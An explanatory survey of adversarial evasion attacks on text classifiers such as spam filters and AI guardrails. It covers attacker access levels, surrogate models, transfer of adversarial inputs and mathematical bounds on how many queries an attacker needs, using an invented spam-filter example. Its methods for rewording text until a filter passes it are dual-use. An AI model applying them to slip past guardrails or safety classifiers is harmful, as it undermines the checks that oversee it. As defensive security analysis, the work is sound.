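# When attackers on deployed text classifiers need access to a model

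## Text classifiers and the kinds of access an attacker can have

A text classifier is a model that assigns text to a category, such as spam or not spam. Email services run classifiers on incoming mail, and online platforms run them on posts to find abuse. Guardrails, the filters that check what goes into or comes out of an AI system, also use them. Anyone whose text a classifier blocks has a motive to reword it until it passes. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered so that a classifier mislabels it, while keeping its meaning or function the same.

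How hard such an input is to find depends in part on what the attacker can see. Most deployed classifiers show outsiders only a verdict. An attacker may therefore start with a model whose internals are open, then try whatever worked there on the closed classifier. This first stage takes time and skill, and it is unclear whether it adds much for someone who can already send text to the closed classifier and see the results. The answer matters to companies deciding whether to publish a filter's internals or how many inputs to accept from one customer.

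### From words to a verdict

The simplest text classifiers hold one number, or weight, for each word. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), a study of spam filters, describes a linear classifier as a list of feature weights and a threshold. The filter adds up the weights of the words it finds in a message to get a score, and labels the message spam if the score is above the threshold. In symbols, it blocks a message when w · x > T, where x records which words the message contains, w holds the weights and T is the threshold.

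In this invented example, a spam filter gives "claim" a weight of +0.8, "free" +1.2, "prize" +2.0, "school" −0.9, "meeting" −1.5, and every other word zero. The threshold for blocking a message is 2.3. "Claim your free prize" scores 0.8 + 1.2 + 2.0 = 4.0, so the filter blocks it. "Free lunch after the meeting" scores −0.3 and passes. If a parents' association writes "Claim your free prize at the school fair", the message scores 3.1 and is blocked. Blocking a legitimate message like this is a false positive, and letting spam pass is a false negative. Raising the threshold to 3.5 would let the association's message pass, but also any spam that scored 3.2. Where the scores of legitimate and unwanted messages overlap, moving the threshold can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

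Real filters learn their weights from examples. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) uses naive Bayes, a statistical method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. A word's weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, so a word with a weight of +2.0 is about seven times as common in spam. The filter adds these weights to a starting value for how common spam is overall, which is zero if half of all mail is spam. The threshold follows from the relative harm of the two errors. If blocking a legitimate message does ten times the harm of letting a spam message through, the filter should block only when the odds of spam exceed ten to one, which puts the threshold at 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten.

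Some filters use more than one threshold. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes SpamBayes, an open statistical filter that compares a message's score with two thresholds and returns spam, not spam or unsure. The user doesn't need to see the score, but the unsure verdict reveals a little more about where it falls than a two-way verdict would.

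A model's parameters are the numbers set by training. In the invented filter, these are the word weights. A neural network may have billions of parameters, arranged in layers, and none of them belongs to a single word. Its last step is still much the same as the filter's. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) states in its formal set-up that a classifier typically gets its label by comparing a continuous score with a threshold.

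The gradient describes how the score changes as each part of the input changes. For a linear filter, the gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every message. For a neural network, it differs from one input to the next, and anyone who has the parameters can compute it exactly. The gradient is less useful for text than for images because a pixel can change very slightly, whereas a message either contains a word or does not. For text, the gradient can at most show which parts of a message affect the score most. The altered message must also still make sense to its reader. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) name these as the main difficulties for attacks on language models and text classifiers in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

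Scores reveal much more than verdicts. Suppose "Claim your free prize" scores 4.0 and "Claim your prize" scores 2.8, and both are classified as spam. An observer who sees the scores can work out that "free" has a weight of 1.2, while one who sees only the verdicts learns just that removing "free" didn't change the result.

### The levels of access

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes an attacker's knowledge using four components: the training data D, the features X that the model extracts from an input, the learning algorithm f and the trained parameters w. An attacker with perfect knowledge has all four, written θ = (D, X, f, w). A hat marks a component that the attacker can only estimate, so an attacker who knows the features and the learning algorithm, but must substitute other data and parameters, has θ = (D̂, X, f, ŵ).

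Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks into white-box, grey-box and black-box. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture (the arrangement of its parts) and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system or how it was trained, but may be able to submit inputs and see outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and may, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters, or have data that resemble the training data.

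The line between grey-box and white-box access is not firm. The NIST taxonomy includes under grey-box access an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but has not seen the training data. In discussing altered inputs, however, it describes a white-box attacker as one who knows the architecture and parameters, and does not mention the data. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, also defines white-box access as complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. This definition is more practical for attacks on a finished classifier, because the model and its parameters are enough to compute every score and gradient.

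Vassilev and colleagues divide black-box attacks into score-based attacks, where the attacker receives the model's confidence scores, and decision-based attacks, where the attacker receives only the final label. Someone attacking a spam filter or a guardrail usually receives only the label.

| Level of access to the target | Parameters and gradient | Architecture, training data | Score for a chosen input | Verdict for a chosen input |
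|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| Grey-box | Usually unknown | Partly known | Only if the system returns it | Only if the system returns it |
| Black-box, score-based | Unknown | Unknown | Known | Known |
| Black-box, decision-based | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Known |
| Black-box, no queries | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

In the last row, the attacker cannot test anything before the final attempt. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, treats this case as a separate setting. Its example is a malware author who can reach the victim's detector only by sending the malware itself. Where queries are possible, the attacker still has a query budget, the number of inputs that the target will accept. Rate limits, fees and the attacker's wish to stay unnoticed may keep this budget small. Vassilev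 and colleagues call the number of queries the primary challenge of black-box attacks and report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. That figure is for machine-learning classifiers in general and may not hold for text filters, where each change has to leave a readable message.

"No knowledge" is also an exaggeration, as Biggio and Roli argue. Someone attacking a spam filter knows its purpose, and can infer that it was trained on spam and ordinary mail and that it responds to something in the words or the layout. Without at least a rough idea of which changes could affect the output, an attacker would learn nothing useful from queries. A black-box attacker on a familiar task therefore starts with estimates of all four components, some of them quite good. This matters when measuring how much an attacker gains from having a model to study, because part of what the attacker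 would learn from it may already be common knowledge.

In published results, attacks that use more information about a model's output do not always succeed more often. Suya and colleagues built a stronger attack for image classifiers that return scores for only their few most likely labels. It beat earlier attacks for that setting but did worse than existing attacks that use only the top label. An attacker with the scores could ignore them and use the label-only attack, so the extra information cannot have been a handicap. The label-only attacks did better because researchers had put more work into them. Attack success rates, meaning the share of attempted inputs that the target misclassifies as the attacker wants, therefore reflect how well developed the methods are as well as how useful the information is.

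### Surrogate models and two-stage attacks

An attacker who lacks access to the target's internals can use a surrogate model, which stands in for the closed target and to which the attacker has white-box access. The surrogate may be a published model for a similar task or one that the attacker has trained. An adversarial input made for the surrogate transfers if it also fools the target. In a two-stage attack, the attacker first studies a surrogate and then tries to fool the closed target.

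Biggio and colleagues described an early version of the surrogate attack in their work on detectors of malicious PDF files. Their attacker with limited knowledge knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither its parameters nor its training data. The attacker gathers a separate set of examples from a similar source, trains a surrogate on it, and looks for an input x with a low surrogate score, ĝ(x), subject to a limit on how far x may move from the original. In spam filtering, the limit could be a number of changed words, so that the message keeps its meaning. The attacker wants the target's score, g(x), to be low too, but has no guarantee that it will be. According to Suya and colleagues, success depends on how similar the two models are, especially near the decision boundary, and on whether the attack exploits something general or only a quirk of the surrogate.

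The two stages can be combined. Biggio and colleagues point out that, when the target gives feedback, it makes sense to train the surrogate on the labels the target assigns. Suya and colleagues call methods that combine a surrogate with queries "hybrid attacks" and find two main types. In one, the surrogate provides better starting points for the queries or narrows their search. In the other, the target's outputs are used to improve the surrogate. Attacks of the second type are harder to classify by the access they need, because a surrogate built from ten thousand of the target's outputs is partly a product of black-box access. Their success is therefore poor evidence that an attacker needs a ready-made open model.

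### The worst case and the realistic case

Attackers seldom have the parameters of the system they want to defeat. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, acknowledges this but still analyses an attacker who has them, because the result puts an upper bound on the damage. Vassilev and colleagues give the same justification, noting that white-box analysis rests on very strong assumptions and is mainly used to test a system against worst-case adversaries and to evaluate possible protections.

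The bound holds because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, simply by ignoring the extra knowledge. The best possible white-box attack therefore succeeds at least as often as the best possible black-box attack with the same limits on changing the input. A filter that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack under those limits, but a filter that has withstood black-box attacks may still fail against someone who obtains its parameters. Carlini and colleagues state only the implication from white-box to black-box robustness.

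The bound applies to the best possible attack, but experiments can measure only attacks that people have thought of. Carlini and colleagues describe defences that distort the gradient, so attacks that follow it fail even though just as many inputs still fool the model. An attacker who estimates the gradient from the model's outputs can succeed where the naive white-box attack failed. A low success rate in a white-box test may therefore reflect a weak attack, especially if a black-box attack does better.

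A second argument for assuming the worst case comes from cryptography. According to Kerckhoffs' principle, from 1883, the security of a system should not depend on keeping its design secret. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender some secrets, provided that they are easy to replace and cannot be extracted through queries. An encryption key meets both conditions. A trained classifier's parameters seem much less suitable, because replacing them requires retraining and each answer reveals something about them, as the example of "free" showed on a small scale.

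Black-box access is the more realistic assumption for most attackers. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because these attacks use only the interfaces a system offers for normal use. The assumption suits filters whose makers publish neither parameters nor training data. It is less realistic when a company deploys an openly available model unchanged, because an attacker who recognised the model could download it.

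*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that white-box access became the most common setting for tests, partly because researchers published their models and defences. Many experiments therefore assume an attacker with more access than most outsiders have. Their results can show that a classifier has weaknesses, but not how often an outsider with a limited query budget would find them.

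### From spam filters to neural networks

The disagreement over what to assume about attackers is about as old as the field. Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Changing a spam message makes it less useful to the adversary, since a message changed too much no longer sells the product. The adversary therefore alters a message only when getting it past the filter is worth more than what the changes lose. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows everything relevant about the other, including the filter's learnt model, and admitted that this was unlikely in practice.

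A year later, Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic. They argued that real adversaries have to learn about a classifier from prior knowledge, observation and experiment. Their attacker sees only the filter's verdicts and starts with one message that it blocks and one that it passes. The attacker wants to find a low-cost message that gets through, which doesn't require a complete copy of the filter. They proved that, for linear filters, a manageable number of queries is enough to find one under certain assumptions about costs.

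Lowd and Meek's companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, compared passive attackers, who get no feedback from the filter, with active attackers, who do. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) summarised the results for a naive Bayes filter. Without feedback, adding random or common words was ineffective, but choosing words with better information about legitimate mail did get spam through. The two attacks that used feedback were very effective. So there was evidence, well before anyone attacked a neural network in this way, that information about the target helps an attacker a great deal, and that an attacker can collect some of it by querying the filter.

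In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image. Biggio and colleagues independently used gradients against several kinds of classifier in the same year. Biggio and Roli point out that the subject goes back to work on spam filters in 2004, although many later papers date it from the work on images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent mathematical study of the effect in image networks.

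Szegedy and colleagues also reported that adversarial inputs can transfer between networks. They altered images of handwritten digits to fool one model, then fed them to others that differed in design or settings. The second model got between 2 and 87 per cent of the images wrong, depending on the pair. The highest error rate came from two simple linear models that differed in a single training setting. These results vary too much to support a general claim that adversarial inputs do or do not transfer. They also come from images, which an attacker can alter far more finely than a sentence.

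### What a model to study could add

We need evidence of how much a surrogate raises an attacker's success rate. Let S₀(q) be the success rate of an attacker who has q queries to the closed target and no surrogate, and let S₁(q) be the success rate of an equally skilled attacker who has the same q queries and a surrogate to study beforehand. The value of the surrogate is S₁(q) − S₀(q). We can also measure this value by the number of queries the surrogate saves at a fixed success rate. The surrogate may be nearly the only source of information beyond general knowledge of the task when the attacker has no queries, but with a very large query budget, the target's answers may give the attacker most of what they could have learned from the surrogate, and the difference may shrink towards zero. Deployed filters lie between these extremes.

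High success with a surrogate does not show that the surrogate helped, because the same attacker might have done as well without it. Comparing two published attacks does not show this either if one had resources that the other lacked. For example, one paper reported that its new attack on image classifiers beat an earlier one, but the ranking no longer held when Suya and colleagues gave the earlier attack surrogate models as well. A sound test gives both attackers the same feedback, query budget and freedom to alter the text, and varies only whether they have a model to study.

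## Mathematical limits on attacking a classifier through its answers

An attacker would gain almost nothing from a surrogate model if a few of a filter's verdicts were enough to work out how to fool it. How much an attacker can learn from verdicts is partly a mathematical question. Researchers have proved upper bounds, which show that a certain number of queries is enough for an attack, and lower bounds, which show that no attacker can succeed with fewer than a certain number. Most of the proofs concern classifiers much simpler than the ones now in use.

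### Linear filters

Lowd and Meek's attacker, who starts with one blocked and one accepted message, also knows which features the filter uses and can get a verdict on any combination of them. A cost function measures how much the changes spoil the message:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

Here x* is the message the attacker would most like to send, and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name from an advertisement would probably have a higher cost than removing most other words. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message the filter accepts.

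An attack counts as efficient if it finds an accepted message whose cost is within some factor of the minimum, using only polynomially many queries. The number of queries must grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the space needed to write down the filter and the starting messages.

Suppose a spammer wants to get "Claim your free prize" past the hypothetical spam filter described earlier, which has a threshold of 2.3. The message scores 4.0, and each word added or removed counts as one change. Removing "prize" lowers the score to 2.0, so the minimum is one change. Removing both "claim" and "free" also lowers it to 2.0, but takes two changes. An attack that guarantees at most twice the minimum number of changes might end with either message.

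Lowd and Meek proved that if the features of such a filter can take any numerical value, an efficient attack can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimal cost, for any ε above zero. They proved a weaker guarantee, a factor of two, for features that only record whether a word is present. This guarantee holds only when every change has the same cost, so it doesn't cover a spammer who assigns a cost of five to removing "prize" and a cost of one to removing any other word.

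Features that record whether a word is present are harder because the attacker can't adjust them gradually. Lowd and Meek showed that deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. A word with a tiny weight matters only if some combination of other words brings the score almost exactly to the threshold. Even with the weights, checking for such a combination can be as hard as deciding whether some of the integers in a long list add up to a given total. The factor-of-two result shows that an attacker can avoid this problem and still get a message through with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

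A polynomial number of queries can still be too many in practice. Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of linear filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages, which yielded almost 290,000 features, and simulated attackers who knew only a list of 1,000 or 23,000 English words. When the attack worked, its median cost was between 10 and 17 per cent above the minimum, and its cost was never more than 50 per cent above. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list. In 16 per cent of runs against one filter and 28 per cent against the other, the attacker could not begin because it found no word that changed a verdict. Lowd and Meek had designed their method to be easy to analyse, and expected that domain knowledge could greatly reduce the number of queries. A surrogate is one possible source of such knowledge.

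Some classifiers are far harder to attack by querying them than by reading their rules. Lowd and Meek describe a rule over yes/no features that accepts exactly two inputs. The attacker already has one but would much prefer to use the other. Each failed query rules out a single combination of features, and 30 features have more than a billion combinations. Someone who could read the rule would need no queries. Nobody would filter email this way, since the rule would block almost all legitimate mail, but the example shows that no general theorem can guarantee that a small number of queries can always replace white-box access.

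### Evading a classifier without copying it

Lowd and Meek's attack on filters with numerical features estimates the filter's weights. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, showed that this step is unnecessary and extended the theory to a larger family of classifiers. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a ball but not a ring. A classifier is convex-inducing if either the inputs it blocks or the inputs it accepts form a convex set. Linear filters qualify because a flat boundary leaves a convex set on each side. So does an anomaly detector that accepts only inputs within a fixed distance of a typical input.

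For this whole family, an attacker can use polynomially many queries to find an accepted input whose cost is within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, provided that costs add up feature by feature as in Lowd and Meek's formula. Reconstructing the boundary would take far more queries, and for general convex sets the number can grow exponentially with the number of features.

Copying a classifier differs from evading it because many classifiers are consistent with any set of answers. An attacker who wants to copy the target has to tell these candidates apart, but evasion requires only one input that all of them would accept and that changes the attacker's original input little more than necessary. Showing that a filter is hard to copy therefore doesn't show that it is hard to evade.

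The number of queries needed varies greatly within the family. In their 2010 preprint, Nelson and colleagues found that it grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, D, when the blocked inputs form the convex set. When the accepted inputs form the convex set, their method needs on the order of D⁵ queries. That counts as efficient in theory because it is polynomial in D, but it is impractical with 1,000 features, which would require 10¹⁵ queries before counting constants and logarithmic factors.

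They also proved lower bounds for the case in which the blocked inputs form the convex set. In the worst case, any attacker needs at least D queries. If cost is the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs, instead of a sum over features, the minimum becomes

α^((D − 2)/2), where α = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1).

If an attacker accepts twice the minimal cost, then ε = 1 and α = 4/3. The bound is then about 1.3 million queries with 100 features and more than 10⁶² with 1,000. Only the way of measuring cost has changed from before, not the classifiers or their verdicts. For email, a sum over features is the more natural measure because it roughly corresponds to the number of words changed.

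These lower bounds apply to the hardest classifier in the family and to an attacker who knows only which family the target belongs to and relies on queries alone. They do not cover an attacker with a good surrogate, who may already know roughly where the boundary lies.

The upper bounds also assume conditions that favor the attacker, who can query any point in feature space, always gets a correct answer, and faces a classifier that doesn't change. Nelson and colleagues list problems that may arise in practice. Answers may be noisy or only partly visible, and the attacker may know only some of the features. Each query also has to be a real object, such as an email, and it can be hard to write an email with a chosen set of feature values. Queries that resemble the message the attacker wants to send may also reveal the plan.

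### One scale from black-box to white-box

In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) study how many queries an attacker needs to do about as well as someone with white-box access. They treat black-box and white-box access as the two ends of a scale measured in queries, because an attacker with unlimited queries could learn the verdict on every possible input, which for this purpose is as good as having the parameters. Their attacker wants to fool the classifier on many inputs, whereas a spammer may need to get only one message through.

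In their definition, someone trains a classifier f on m examples drawn at random from some source, and an attacker may move each input by at most ε. The adversarial risk, AR(f, ε), is the share of inputs for which some permitted change produces a wrong verdict. This is the most an attacker with full knowledge of f could achieve.

The black-box attacker sends up to q queries, each of which can depend on earlier answers, and gets a yes-or-no answer to each. The attacker then commits to a rule for altering every input. The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attacker's rule causes errors on at least half as many inputs as an attacker with full knowledge could, with a probability of at least 0.99 over the random draw of training data. For example, if an attacker with full knowledge could make the classifier wrong on 40 per cent of inputs, the rule must make it wrong on at least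 20 per cent, with the same 0.99 probability. The half and the 0.99 are conventions, and a more general definition allows other values.

Głuch and Urbanke modelled this on experiments in which attackers trained a surrogate on the target's answers and then relied on attacks that fooled the surrogate to fool the target too. Their attacker, however, is much better informed than any real one. It knows the source of the data, the correct label for every input and the training method, and has unlimited computing power. It lacks only the knowledge of which examples the defender drew and of any random choices made in training.

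An attacker with this knowledge could train any number of surrogates with the defender's own method on data from the same source. The query complexity is therefore the number of queries still needed after the best possible first stage, short of obtaining the target itself. It sets a limit on S₁(q), the success rate with a surrogate. It doesn't give the difference between S₁(q) and S₀(q), the success rate without one, because an attacker without a surrogate may need many more queries and the theorem doesn't give the number.

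### The lower bound and why it holds

Głuch and Urbanke's central theorem is that the number of queries must satisfy

q ≥ log₂[(1 − κ) / p].

Here κ is the failure probability the attacker can tolerate. p is the largest chance that any one fixed rule for altering inputs, chosen without queries, would succeed against a classifier trained on unknown data.

Suppose the best fixed rule works against only one in 1,024 of the classifiers that training might have produced, so p = 1/1024, and the attacker may fail one time in a hundred, so κ = 0.01. Then (1 − κ)/p = 0.99 × 1,024 = 1,013.76. The base-2 logarithm of this is about 9.99, so the attacker needs at least 10 queries.

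Głuch and Urbanke prove the theorem using entropy, a measure of uncertainty, but simple counting gives the same result. One yes/no answer can lead the attacker to at most two different rules, two answers to four, and q answers to 2^q. Each rule works against at most a share p of the possible classifiers, so together the rules cover at most 2^q × p. That total has to reach 1 − κ. If p is 1/1024, nine queries let the attacker choose among 512 rules, which cover at most half of the possible classifiers. Ten queries allow 1,024 rules, which might cover all of them.

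The counting argument also shows how much more informative answers lower the minimum number of queries. A filter that returns spam, not spam or unsure can lead to 3^q different rules, and one that returns a score with 100 possible values can lead to 100^q. The table gives the minimum for each type of answer when κ = 0.01.

| Best fixed rule succeeds against | Two possible verdicts | Three possible verdicts | 100 possible scores |
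|---|---|---|---|
| 1 classifier in 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 13 | 3 |
| 1 in a billion | 30 | 19 | 5 |

*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) derives a related rule for attacks on language models, in which the minimum number of queries is inversely proportional to the information each answer reveals.

Making the best fixed rule a thousand times less likely to succeed raises the minimum number of yes/no queries by only about ten. For a minimum in the thousands, a defender needs p, that rule's chance of success, to be so small that writing it out would take hundreds of digits.

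The theorem also applies to transfer. If a fixed rule works against most classifiers trained on data from the same source, its adversarial inputs transfer between them. When transfer is that reliable, p is close to 1 and the bound falls to zero or one query. The bound is large only when errors differ so much between trained classifiers that no rule prepared in advance works against many of them.

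### Nearest neighbours, quadratic networks and accuracy

Getting numbers from the theorem requires calculating or bounding p for a particular training method, and Głuch and Urbanke do this for two artificial tasks. The first uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example. The data lie on two parallel lines in a plane, one for each class. To cause nearly as much error as full knowledge would allow, an attacker who can move points by a tenth of the distance between the lines needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training examples.

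The reason is that a nearest-neighbour classifier's errors on one stretch of the lines depend only on the examples that fell nearby, so they give almost no information about errors further along. An attacker who wants a rule for the whole length has to investigate it piece by piece. Głuch and Urbanke expect similar behaviour in higher dimensions but have not proved it.

By contrast, a linear classifier trained on the same data has a single straight line as its boundary, which an attacker can locate approximately by finding two points on it. The number of queries stays the same however many training examples there were. For the same task and data, the choice of training method can therefore determine whether the attacker needs more queries as the training set grows.

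In the other task, inputs lie on one of two spheres with the same centre, and a small neural network has to tell which. Głuch and Urbanke study quadratic networks, which square the values in their middle layer. Such a network learns a boundary that is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. In earlier experiments by other researchers, one such network with 500-dimensional inputs had an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰ on ordinary inputs, yet small changes to those inputs could make it misclassify about half of them.

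For this task, Głuch and Urbanke give a lower bound on the number of queries that is proportional to d, the dimension of the input. They proved it only for a simplified model in which all the network's errors lie in one cap-shaped patch facing an unknown direction. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack, because its errors form a more complicated pattern. They also expect that an attack can succeed with on the order of d² queries, because about d² numbers are enough to describe an ellipsoid. For an input with 500 dimensions, d² is 250,000, but the proofs leave the constant factors open, so neither 500 nor 250,000 is a prediction of how many queries an attack would need.

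A further theorem links the number of queries to accuracy. Let δ be the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs and η its adversarial risk. Suppose that, over random draws of the training data, the trained classifier gets each input within the attacker's reach wrong with probability at most Cδ. Then the query complexity is at least log₂[η / (3Cδ)].

With an error rate of one in a million, an adversarial risk of one half and C = 1, this comes to at least 18 queries. With an error rate of one in a hundred, respectable for many text filters, it comes to 5. These numbers are already small, and they fall as C grows. If some inputs are a thousand times more likely than average to fool a newly trained classifier, the 18 falls to 8. Real filters may well have shared blind spots, such as a new slang term that no available training set contains. Evidence that adversarial inputs transfer between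 models trained on different samples is evidence that C is large.

### What secret training data protect

Głuch and Urbanke's bounds depend entirely on what the attacker doesn't know about training. A deterministic training method always produces the same classifier from the same data, so an attacker who also has the training set can run the method to get an exact copy of the target. The attacker can then find all the target's errors in the copy, without querying the target. In terms of the theorem, only one classifier is possible, so a fixed rule can succeed with certainty, which makes p = 1 and puts the bound below zero.

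Under these assumptions, publishing the training data and method gives an attacker as much information as publishing the parameters. Random choices in training, such as the starting values of a neural network, can restore some of the attacker's uncertainty if the defender keeps them secret. Głuch and Urbanke also describe a way to add randomness to a trained classifier to increase the number of queries an attacker needs.

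Keeping the training set secret does not help, though, if almost any training set would have produced the same classifier. Two naive Bayes filters might each be trained on a separate sample of a million messages from the same email service. The word "prize" would appear in nearly the same proportions of spam and legitimate mail in both samples, so both filters would give it nearly the same weight. A spam message that scored far below the threshold on one would almost certainly pass the other. An attacker could therefore collect a similar training set instead of obtaining the secret one. Secrecy hides much more about a nearest-neighbour classifier, because each stored example shapes the boundary around it.

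An attacker who knows part of the training data falls between these cases. The theorem holds for any random process that generates the data, so it also applies to the part the attacker doesn't know. If the defender took most of the data from a public collection and the attacker has that portion, only the rest is uncertain. On average, learning part of the data can only raise the chance that the best rule prepared in advance succeeds. It therefore helps a defender to know how much the finished classifier would change if the secret part of the data had been different.

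### How far the results reach

A lower bound of 10 queries shows that 9 are too few, but the true minimum could be 10 million, so a weak bound is not evidence that a filter is easy to attack. Assuming an attacker with unlimited computing power helps the defender, because a limit that holds for that attacker also holds for a real one. But it also makes the bound a poor forecast, because a real attacker cannot work out the most informative question to ask each time and may need far more queries.

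A query complexity of zero can even be a sign of safety. On the two-line task, Głuch and Urbanke note that one common type of linear classifier places its boundary midway between the lines when it has enough data, so moving a point by a tenth of the gap never causes an error. Even an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier can't cause an error with such a move, so an attacker who sends no queries does equally well. Interpreting the number of queries therefore also requires knowing how much damage a white-box attacker could do.

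The number of queries an attacker needs also depends on the goal. Głuch and Urbanke require a rule that works across a large share of all inputs, while Lowd and Meek's attacker wants one acceptable message. To attack a single input to a nearest-neighbour classifier, an attacker may only need to explore the area around that input, however many training examples the classifier stores elsewhere. A classifier can therefore have a large query complexity in Głuch and Urbanke's sense even if an attack on one particular message takes few queries. They acknowledge that counting queries for a given input would be an equally valid definition.

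Their inputs are also points in a continuous space, where arbitrarily small changes are possible, unlike in text. One could represent text as a list of numbers and apply the theorems to the list, but most nearby lists would not correspond to any sentence. The counting argument doesn't depend on continuous inputs and would work for rules that reword text if someone could calculate p, but none of the worked cases includes that calculation for a text classifier.

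### Later theory for text and other discrete inputs

In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved under simplifying assumptions that the effect of word changes on some popular neural text classifiers is submodular, meaning that a given change adds less the more changes the attacker has already made. A simple search therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the effect of the best possible set of changes.

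That guarantee may not be enough to change a verdict. "Claim your free prize" scores 1.7 above the invented filter's threshold. If the best permitted changes would lower its score by 2.0, the search is guaranteed to lower it by only about 1.26, so the message might stay blocked. The attacker must also be able to measure the effect of each change, which is usually impossible when the target returns only a verdict. The theorem therefore applies mainly to attackers who have a surrogate or a target that returns scores.

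*Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack*, a later study of discrete data, still treats two basic questions as open: what makes such an attack tractable, and whether one can prove how well it performs. It notes that gradient methods are limited on discrete inputs, and that older techniques for making a discrete problem continuous need a simple classifier, such as a linear one, and become infeasible for deep neural networks.

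Other work assumes less about the classifier and more about the data. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) considers inputs whose features are statistically independent, and measures an attack by the number of features it changes. When there are many such features, any set of inputs that isn't too small lies within comparatively few changes of most other inputs, a property called concentration of measure. If the set of inputs a classifier gets wrong isn't too small, most inputs therefore have an error nearby. The paper proves that an attacker can find such errors in polynomial time, so a defender cannot rely on the search being too hard to compute. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) improves the bounds to the best possible. Its method needs only samples from the data source and yes/no answers about whether the classifier gets an input wrong,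 so it does not require the classifier's parameters.

Words in a message are not independent, which limits what the theorem implies for text filters. "Free" makes "prize" more likely, and grammar rules out most combinations of words. Changing a few features without regard to meaning will often produce a message that no reader would accept. The theorem shows that changing a few features is enough to cause an error, but not that the resulting message would be readable and still sell the product.

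Defenders face mathematical limits too. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) studies yes/no features and an attacker who can flip a limited number of them. The number of training examples needed for a robust classifier grows exponentially with the number of flips allowed, even for very simple rules that fire only when every feature on a list is present. A text filter that has to withstand many changed words could therefore need far more data than one that has to withstand two or three.

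Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, asks whether defenders can reduce this burden by sending their own queries during training. Asking for the correct labels of inputs near the training examples does not increase the number of flips that such simple rules can withstand when all inputs are equally likely. A more powerful query checks whether the current classifier is right everywhere within a certain distance of an example. For many types of classifier, robust learning without assumptions about the data is impossible if that distance is smaller than the attacker's reach, but becomes possible when the two are equal.

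*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) proves that every learning task has at least one of three things: a watermark that nobody can remove from a model, a defence against adversarial inputs, or a transferable attack. Tasks with a bounded VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different labellings a family of classifiers can produce, allow a defence even against attackers with unlimited computing power, so they have no transferable attack in the paper's formal sense. Linear classifiers with a fixed number of features have a bounded VC dimension, but Lowd and Meek's theorems about evading them still hold, because the new theorem proves that a defence exists for the task, and an ordinary spam filter may not include it.

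## Experiments on whether inputs that fool one classifier fool another

Głuch and Urbanke's lower bound falls to zero or one query when adversarial inputs transfer reliably between classifiers trained on similar data. Only experiments can show how often that happens. Researchers usually test this by altering inputs until the inputs fool a surrogate model, then giving the same inputs to a second model and counting its errors.

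Some experiments report a transfer rate, which is the share of inputs fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. Others report an attack success rate, which is the share of all the attacker's inputs that fool the target. Suppose a spammer alters 1,000 messages, 600 of them fool the surrogate, and 240 of those 600 also fool the target. The transfer rate is 40 per cent. If none of the other 400 messages fool the target, the attack success rate is 24 per cent. The target may also misclassify unaltered inputs, and the attack doesn't cause those mistakes. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, therefore counted only inputs that both models classified correctly before the change.

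### Similar boundaries

Models trained for the same task may learn similar boundaries, like the two naive Bayes filters that gave "prize" nearly the same weight.

Tramèr and colleagues measured this similarity for three kinds of classifier on handwritten digits and Android malware. They moved in a straight line from an ordinary input until they reached a model's decision boundary, where its classification changes, and compared the distances for different models. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to the boundary. This held in random directions as well as in the directions an attacker would choose.

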